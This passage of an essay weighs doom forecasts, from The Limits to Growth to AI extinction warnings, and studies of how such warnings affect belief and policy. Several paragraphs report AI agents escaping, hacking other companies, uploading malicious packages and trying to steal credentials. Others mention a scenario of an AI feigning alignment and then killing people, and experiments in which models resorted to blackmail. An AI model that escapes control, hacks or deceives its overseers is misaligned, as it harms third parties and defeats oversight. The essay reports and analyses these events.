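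The book uses chromium, one of the metals in Simon's bet, to show why much larger supplies don't solve this problem. Known reserves would last 420 years if annual use stayed constant. But use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year, and at that rate the reserves would last about 95 years (ln(1 + 0.026 × 420) ÷ 0.026). Five times as much chromium would last only about 154 years.

A table in the book gives the same calculation for other resources. By that calculation, known reserves of oil would last 20 years. The modellers expected companies to find more oil, and they also printed a longer figure for that case. Critics have often wrongly said that the 20-year figure was a prediction that oil would run out by 1992.

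Most of the book's results are scenarios, which describe what would happen under given assumptions. The standard run assumes no great change in how people behave. Other runs add more resources, cleaner industry, higher crop yields or better birth control. In one of them, population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1990, and no collapse comes before 2100. Events can't refute a scenario if its assumptions didn't hold. But the modellers did make one forecast with a date, that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, if trends continued.

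### The economists' attack and the later data

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, attacked World3's predecessor in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who built the model, had hardly checked its assumptions against evidence and had left out both prices and continuing technical progress. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and switch to substitutes. Nordhaus made similar objections in 1992 to the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*.

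A group at the University of Sussex criticised World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). One member, Christopher Freeman, called the approach "Malthus with a computer", after the English economist who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow food. The group found that the model's runs no longer ended in collapse if technology improved by one or two per cent every year, whereas the original runs had mostly assumed one-off improvements.

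In the chromium example, suppose that demand for the jobs chromium does grows by 2.6 per cent a year, but engineers learn to do the same job with 2 per cent less metal each year. Use of the metal then grows by only about 0.6 per cent a year, and the same reserves last about 210 years instead of 95. If the savings fully offset the growth in demand, the reserves last the full 420 years.

The modellers answered that new technology takes time and costs money, and that solving one shortage lets growth continue until it reaches another. The economists have been mostly right about metals so far, but they are less convincing about pollution. A mine owner can charge more when ore is scarce, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so people can emit carbon dioxide for free unless governments make them pay.

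Later researchers compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that the first 30 years had followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington found that two other runs now matched best, one with double the resources and one with very rapid technical progress. Growth stops fairly soon in both, but only the first ends in a steep collapse.

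These studies show that the modellers described growth quite well, but they can't yet show whether the modellers were right about the collapse, though people sometimes cite them as proof that the book was right. The runs differ little in their early decades, when nearly everything goes up. If one doctor expects a healthy man of 40 to die at 60 and another expects him to live to 90, his good health at 45 supports neither prediction. Researchers also have to choose real-world measures to stand for "resources" and "pollution", and a different choice can change which run fits best.

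### Pinker's general argument

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has tried to turn cases like these into a general argument. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he noted that people have been announcing the end of the world at least since the Hebrew prophets. He thinks vivid stories make disasters seem more likely than they are, and that prophets of doom seem wise while calmer people seem naive. He regards climate change and nuclear war as real, unsolved problems, but he classed extinction by AI with the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began.

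He also argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. These fears didn't come from doom books, but they show what governments may do to prevent an imagined disaster. Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* worried that enforcing the treaty it proposes could also be catastrophic.

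His evidence that doom makes people selfish is weaker. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the outlook is bleak, so people must put themselves and their loved ones first. But nearly 80 per cent of all respondents agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. Many evidently agreed with both statements, and a single survey can't show that fear caused either answer.

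In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI system pretends to be on humanity's side until 2030 and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate but stood by his view that most such scenarios are "preposterous". Two months later, Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer essay that separates AI safety from AI doom and attacks Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange by Robbins (2026), Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points". He also thinks that AI's need for chips and electricity made by people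 protects us, and he wants governments to regulate AI without banning it.

Someone can want companies to test their systems and pay for the damage they cause without believing that everyone may die, so it makes sense to separate safety from doom. But the two beliefs lead to different rules. A government that expects only ordinary accidents can tighten the rules after each one, as governments have done with cars and aircraft. The rules have to be strict beforehand if one possible accident would kill everyone, so Pinker also needs to show that extinction is too unlikely to plan for.

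In 2018 he thought it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would hand it control without testing it. That argument has been less reassuring since 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped and hacked other companies. In the same essay he described some doomsday scenarios as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but if the probabilities are unknown, nobody can call them minuscule. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of people who invent a number because the question is too complicated, and his criticism also applies to numbers close to zero.

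Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, applied the argument from past failures to Pinker himself. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander pointed out that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

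What history suggests about warnings of superintelligence depends on which past predictions one compares. Many prophecies of doom have failed, but so have a smaller number of predictions that AI was about to stall. Those failed predictions of a stall don't show that AI will kill anyone.

### What ten failures can show

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares older alarms with the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. H.G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close and "cannot be evaded". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. These predictions were presented as certain or nearly certain, whereas the claim about AI implies that we will probably survive the decade. When a predicted disaster doesn't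 happen, that is much stronger evidence against someone who called it certain than against someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance.

Suppose ten people each warn of a different disaster, and each disaster independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each disaster has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that none happens is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

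| True chance of each disaster | Chance that none of 10 happens | Chance that none of 30 happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |

Ten failures therefore all but rule out the idea that people who issue such warnings are usually right. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that such people are right one time in ten. Someone who started out giving equal odds to such warnings being true 10 per cent of the time and never being true should now put the second possibility at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.35), or 74 per cent. That is a substantial change, but it leaves a 26 per cent chance that one warning in ten is true. After thirty failures the second possibility rises to 96 per cent, so a long enough record is evidence against even this more modest claim.

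It is hard to say how many separate false alarms there have been. The Ehrlichs' book, the Paddocks' book and two bestsellers of 1948 all predicted that population would outrun food. The Green Revolution prevented this, so they count as closer to one failure than four. Sceptics also tend to leave out the warnings that came true. Many people predicted a second world war, and epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for years before 2020.

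Whether a warning has proved false also depends on its deadline. If Ord's 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe over a century were spread evenly, each decade would have about a 98 per cent chance of passing safely, so an uneventful ten years would hardly count against his estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident, but their prediction can't fail until somebody builds a superintelligence. The record of other authors is a good reason to distrust such confidence and ask for better evidence, but it can't replace an examination of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

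### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Defenders of doom books often reply that a disaster did not happen because people listened. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example of such a self-defeating prophecy in 1936. Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism encouraged them to form unions, which helped keep the prediction from coming true.

The Ehrlichs can't easily use this defence, because the Green Revolution, which averted the famines, was under way before their book came out. Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966.

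Birth control came too late to make much difference in the 1970s. Dorling credits the book with helping to spread contraception, and world population growth has slowed from about 2 per cent a year to less than 1 per cent. But the world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and 4.1 billion in 1975. Even if the population had stopped growing when the book appeared, there would have been only about 15 per cent fewer people to feed in 1975. The book also said on its opening page that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so its author can't defend the forecast by claiming that action prevented them.

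The Y2K bug is a better test, because some places prepared much more than others. The world spent about $100 billion correcting software, and almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers took the credit, but Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no trouble either. He compares the programmers to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. The lack of trouble among the unprepared is good evidence that the worst predictions were false. It doesn't show that all the money was wasted, because those who did nothing often used programs that somebody else had already corrected, and they tended to depend less on old computers than banks and airlines did.

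The ozone layer is a much better example for the defence. Governments phased out the chemicals because of the warnings, and the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere then began to fall.

### Warnings that nobody could confirm

Nobody would be left to record an extinction warning that came true, so every such warning in the history books has failed. That would be the case no matter how dangerous the world had been.

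If 1,000 planets each faced ten independent dangers, and each danger came with a warning and a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, about 350 planets would survive. Historians on every surviving planet would find ten warnings of extinction, none of which came true. Historians on planets that had ten such warnings but were never in danger would find the same record.

Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should conclude. Of the roughly 1,350 planets that still have historians, 1,000 were always safe. A survivor who reasons as if she could equally well be on any of them should be about 74 per cent confident that hers was safe, the same figure as before. Others answer that she could never have observed her own extinction, so her survival is not evidence either way and she should stay at 50 per cent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom have called this limit on what survivors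 can observe an "anthropic shadow", and argue that it can make people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

This partly defends warnings about superintelligence or the worst kinds of nuclear war, but not *The Population Bomb*, since a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to write about it. It also doesn't excuse authors from looking for evidence, because near misses and smaller disasters leave survivors. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

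## The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies and hide present harms

Some critics of AI warnings care less about whether the forecasts are true than about who benefits from them. They usually argue that extinction talk helps to sell AI, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and that it draws attention away from harm AI is already causing through biased decisions, job losses, surveillance and military use. In 2023, AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a media stunt, and that it made the technology seem more powerful than it is and took the focus off the damage it was causing.

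Extinction warnings could serve AI companies without hiding present harms, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a warning might attract investors without distracting anyone from surveillance, or it might push surveillance out of the news while ruining the companies.

### The critics' case

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna set out the argument at length in *The AI Con* (2025). They think boosters, who promise paradise, and doomers, who predict extinction, are fundamentally alike. According to Scroll.in's review of the book, both groups have an almost religious faith in what the technology can do, and while their quarrel dominates the debate, the companies keep control of how AI develops. In a passage quoted in the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna say that people who cared about humanity's future would be building political support for cutting carbon emissions. Instead,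 they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that need more and more energy.

The science writer Adam Becker makes a broader criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that superintelligence, space colonies and digital immortality all belong to an ideology of technological salvation, which treats every problem as technical, suits an industry that needs endless growth, and promises believers an escape from ordinary human limits. On this view, the fear of a hostile superintelligence and the hope for a friendly one are part of the same fantasy.

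These arguments spread widely in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for a slowdown.

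In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious. They came as people of all parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She thought guessing what the executives believe was a waste of time because, whether or not they are sincere, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru expressed a similar view in an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, which discussed whether the apocalypse story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power.

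Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud, images of child abuse, stolen copyright and political deepfakes as reasons to legislate now. He also complained that the warnings shift the blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, reporters wrote that they had "gone rogue". People who think of the agents as something like a virus are less likely to ask who was careless. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet.

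### Whether the warners mean it

Hardly any of these critics accuse the warners of lying. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, and so does Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it.

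The philosopher Émile Torres goes further in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), which hardly mentions marketing. Torres blames the race to build superintelligence on a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to become something more than human), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres draws on a New York Times profile of Amodei, who in 2007 was excitedly telling a friend about Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and had long worried that the singularity could go wrong. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so he had no AI company to promote when he first took up these ideas. If Torres is right, critics should worry about executives who believe what they say.

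This leaves a weaker form of the advertising claim, that the warnings help companies whatever the warners intend.

### Whether doom sells

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. But most customers want software that does what they tell it to, and the warning is that nobody can make AI do that reliably. His own research also suggests that when companies choose and pay for the message, they prefer to present AI as a harmless assistant. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the ads he describes, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters.

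The claim is more plausible for investors, who may like the idea of a technology too powerful to ignore. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of disaster impress them, and O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, says that such ideas serve the industry's hunger for capital. Investment has certainly grown. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before. They found no evidence that extinction talk caused this, and think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people both more interested in AI and more afraid of it. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he isn't neutral.)

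The years after 2023 provide a rough test of whether fear of extinction was an important reason to invest in AI. By March 2026 extinction had largely dropped out of public debate, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Investors kept putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI during the same period. If it had been an important reason, investment should have slowed as public debate about extinction faded.

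When talk of extinction returned in September, AI shares fell for a few days, as Lennard herself noted. Prices move for many reasons, and the fall was too brief to do serious damage. In November, ten weeks after its employees had talked about human extinction, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. The warnings evidently didn't put investors off much, but the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted them either, because Anthropic also had a popular product.

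### Who gives the warnings

If extinction warnings helped sell AI, the companies with the most to sell should use them most. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would gain from any belief that AI is all-powerful, yet its leaders have generally played down the risk of extinction, and so have Meta's. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument, saying that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out current problems. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco and energy firms did. Critics who dismiss the warnings because they suit Anthropic would, by the same reasoning, have to dismiss the distraction argument because it suits Meta.

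Many of the loudest warnings come from people who want to shut the companies down. Yudkowsky and Soares sell no AI, and their institute spent far more on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than it earned from it. Arc quotes Soares comparing the world to a car heading for a cliff, in which nobody would calmly propose discussing "gravity risk", and he wants governments to stop the car. The book might still raise the companies' prestige by accident, but the treaty it proposes would end their main line of research.

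The companies' response to the summer's hacks also fits badly with a publicity campaign, since a company that thought danger was good for sales would have had little reason to play it down. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), a reply from the left in The Nation, describes how outsiders uncovered much of the story. OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Independent researchers found that agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository used across the industry, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed the incident but insisted that its agents' actions were "benign".

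OpenAI has also complained about the warnings. After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible", as quoted in *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. Police said the man was carrying an anti-AI document.

### What the companies do gain

The critics have a stronger case when they say that fear of extinction gave some companies a reason to exist. Seymour says that people who build a machine they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone justify it by the risk itself. They argue that if careful people don't build it, careless people will. OpenAI's founders used this argument in 2015 to justify competing with DeepMind, which Google had bought, and Amodei later left OpenAI to start a company that put more stress on safety. The argument can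 persuade talented people to join a laboratory they would otherwise oppose. But it assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption, so the same fear leads them to ask for a ban.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways companies may also gain influence. A small group of executives can dominate the conversation about risk by telling regulators that the danger is terrifying and that only the industry understands it. They can also appear to welcome regulation while steering it towards imaginary future machines and away from the products they sell now.

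Ball takes up the point about expertise in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect. He thinks journalists rarely ask Silicon Valley's employees for reasons because it has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's 10 per cent "not unreasonable" on Newsnight, the presenter replied only "Wow". Ball is right that somebody should have asked where the number came from, since an expert on training language models may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the next ten years.

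But the companies haven't consistently welcomed rules about catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after it was amended. If the companies had been warning of extinction to attract this kind of regulation, they should have welcomed the bill.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

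The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is easier to test, at least among ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

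Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked only whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study they used all three questions.

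The table shows how far the existential headlines moved people's answers, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | not asked | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
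| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone.

The headlines increased people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six figures in the remaining rows are also positive, whereas most should be negative if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. In the first study, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. This may be because reading that AI is dangerous makes people warier of it in general.

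The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, when people rated how much impact immediate harms would have. After the correction, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off, so it should not be dismissed. Reading about extinction may make harms such as biased hiring software seem less serious. But the third study included the same question and found a small rise. Its reported figures imply that it could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.4. The headlines may therefore have had a small distracting effect on this measure, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it.

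Participants were also more worried about present harms, and ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses remained their most pressing concerns. Every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of both about equally. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

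Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had once argued that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind before it appeared.

The experiments cover only part of what critics fear. People answered questions straight after reading five short texts, rather than after weeks of alarming news. The rating scales also let them call both dangers serious, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. All three studies took place in 2024, two years before the hacks and the arguments of 2026.

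### Newspapers, legislators and funders

No experiment has tested how institutions divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Hoes and Gilardi's result alongside Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms hard to see. Both could be right, because a parliament may never debate surveillance even if the public cares about it.

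*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that newspapers used the language of danger more often in their coverage of AI after ChatGPT came out. Reporters often wrote of "AI risks" without saying which ones. This suggests that coverage became vaguer, but it can't show whether coverage of extinction took space from coverage of bias or job losses.

Policymakers have considered both the extinction warnings and present harms. Five months after the extinction statement of May 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as larger dangers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the California governor who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk also signed several on deepfakes. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called the fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers,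 according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, loss of control and similar subjects. Its organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

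In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), the hosts discuss a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had just held on the existential threat of AI. Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. When Sanders said that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat, Bender recalled that it had given one of its nine AI forums in 2023 entirely to the subject. The other eight were mainly about other subjects, including jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Maréchal, their guest, had been to a press conference a few weeks earlier at which Sanders and union leaders talked about workers, and she thought it was very good. The panel took time that Sanders could have spent on other subjects, but he hadn't dropped them.

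There is little evidence on funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded and where Hanna works. Its 2021 grant was $1 million over three years, so the annual amount rose by about two-thirds. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These examples suggest that funding did not suddenly collapse, but foundations plan months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction statement. Maréchal worries about money on the other side, saying that effective altruists are paying for congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks. Such money can influence what politicians hear even if none of it would otherwise have gone to her allies.

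Whether the two causes compete depends largely on the remedy. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures serve only one of them. Removing biased material from training data, for example, helps people whom an AI system would treat unfairly but may do nothing to prevent extinction. A law that applied only to future superhuman systems would not affect today's products, which is the outcome the critics fear. By contrast, the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would limit chips and research, removing much of the reason to build the giant data centres that people are protesting against.

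## Whether warnings about AI change what people believe

Critics who say that doom books paralyse readers or distract them from present harms assume that the books change what people believe. Nobody has tested this by assigning people at random to read a whole book. The closest evidence comes from a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a few experiments with shorter texts, and opinion polls.

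### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke about the book to about 180 people at Harvard. He summarised its argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

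For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

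With each range counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The paper's summary also reports a much larger rise in the median, from 50 to 70 per cent. The average gives a better idea of how much opinion moved, because the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next, and a few people changing their answer can be enough to cause a jump.

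Newcomers changed their views most. Of the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts went up, probably because they had already heard the arguments. Two went down, which is too few to show that the talk put experts off.

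The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside events probably don't explain the change. The bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he was hoping for, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. There was also no comparison group, so the surveys can't show whether a good talk by a sceptic would have moved the same people just as far in the other direction.

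The audience was unusual too. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. People who dismiss the idea mostly didn't attend. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The paper describes its other weaknesses fairly openly.

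People, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might be, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident even with an unsound argument.

### Reading about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, though its main question was whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. The researchers found little sign that it does. To check that people's opinions could change at all in one sitting, they also gave one group a set of alarming articles, which they called the Doomsday packet.

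The packet was seven or eight pages long and contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The readers were Americans with no background in computing, and 97 out of 100 passed a comprehension test on the articles. Reading the packet was more like reading a doom book than reading Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines was.

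Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the observed answers are if the reading changed people's opinions than if it had no effect. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for opinions of AI's overall effect on society, which became more negative, and about 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. For fear of losing control of AI, it was 0.68, which is inconclusive because values between a third and 3 don't clearly favour either explanation.

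The first figure is a Bayes factor, which measures how strong the evidence for a change is, so even a small change can produce a very large figure. Opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, a moderate change.

Agreement on the loss-of-control questions fell in every group after the reading, including those who read neutral articles about language models or about recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products). This happened because the researchers asked different questions before and after, to avoid repeating themselves. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which hardly anyone would deny, while the second included whether people may become unable to turn advanced AI off.

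| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday articles | Neutral articles on language models | Neutral articles on recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.10 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 to +0.27 | +0.13 to +0.16 |
| Fear of losing control | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.75 |

Fear of losing control fell least among the Doomsday readers. They ended up about 0.6 points more worried than one would expect from the people who read about recommendation systems, and about 0.2 points more than one would expect from the people who read about language models. The second gap may be smaller because one of the language-model articles said that nobody fully understands how these models work, which is a little alarming. The Bayes factor compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers,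 so it did not measure these differences between groups. The Doomsday articles probably did make people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been.

The alarming articles didn't change all of their readers' beliefs about AI. Readers were about as likely as before to expect it to replace doctors, teachers and other people. The survey didn't ask about extinction, so it can't show whether such articles make people think everyone may die.

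### Which warnings people prefer

Campaigners have drawn a much less encouraging conclusion from a different kind of study. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

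Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. One question might show a message about layoffs, one about children and chatbots, one about human extinction, and one that reads "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." If a respondent picked the layoffs message as most compelling and the therapist message as least, the first gained a point, the second lost one, and the other two scores stayed the same. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, which was enough to rank them.

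Warnings about jobs came first, and warnings about children did nearly as well. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the results section says that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They think the danger is real and say that early warnings of it moved them, but they also have a strategy to recommend, and they wrote the messages themselves. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy message could lower a theme's score. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about average without the line about the therapist.

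This ranking does not contradict the studies in which warnings changed people's minds, because it only compares the 18 messages with one another. A theme could come last even if all 18 would persuade a great many people, or first even if none would persuade anyone.

Suppose that 2 people in 100 sign a petition after reading nothing, 7 in 100 after reading about extinction, and 12 in 100 after reading about jobs. The warning about extinction works, but less well than the one about jobs. Hou and colleagues in effect compared the 7 with the 2, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared the 7 with the 12 (and asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they may do badly). The first comparison is more useful for judging whether a book about extinction achieves anything, and the second for choosing a message when there is only money for one advertisement.

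The petitions' demands may also differ. A person who signs because of layoffs might support retraining schemes and have no opinion on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will make AI a more important issue and so create demand for rules that reduce the larger risks as well. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, gives some support for this. It reports that people backed six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stricter export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore support moderate measures without being persuaded about extinction, though they probably wouldn't support a worldwide halt.

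### Why extinction might be a weak message

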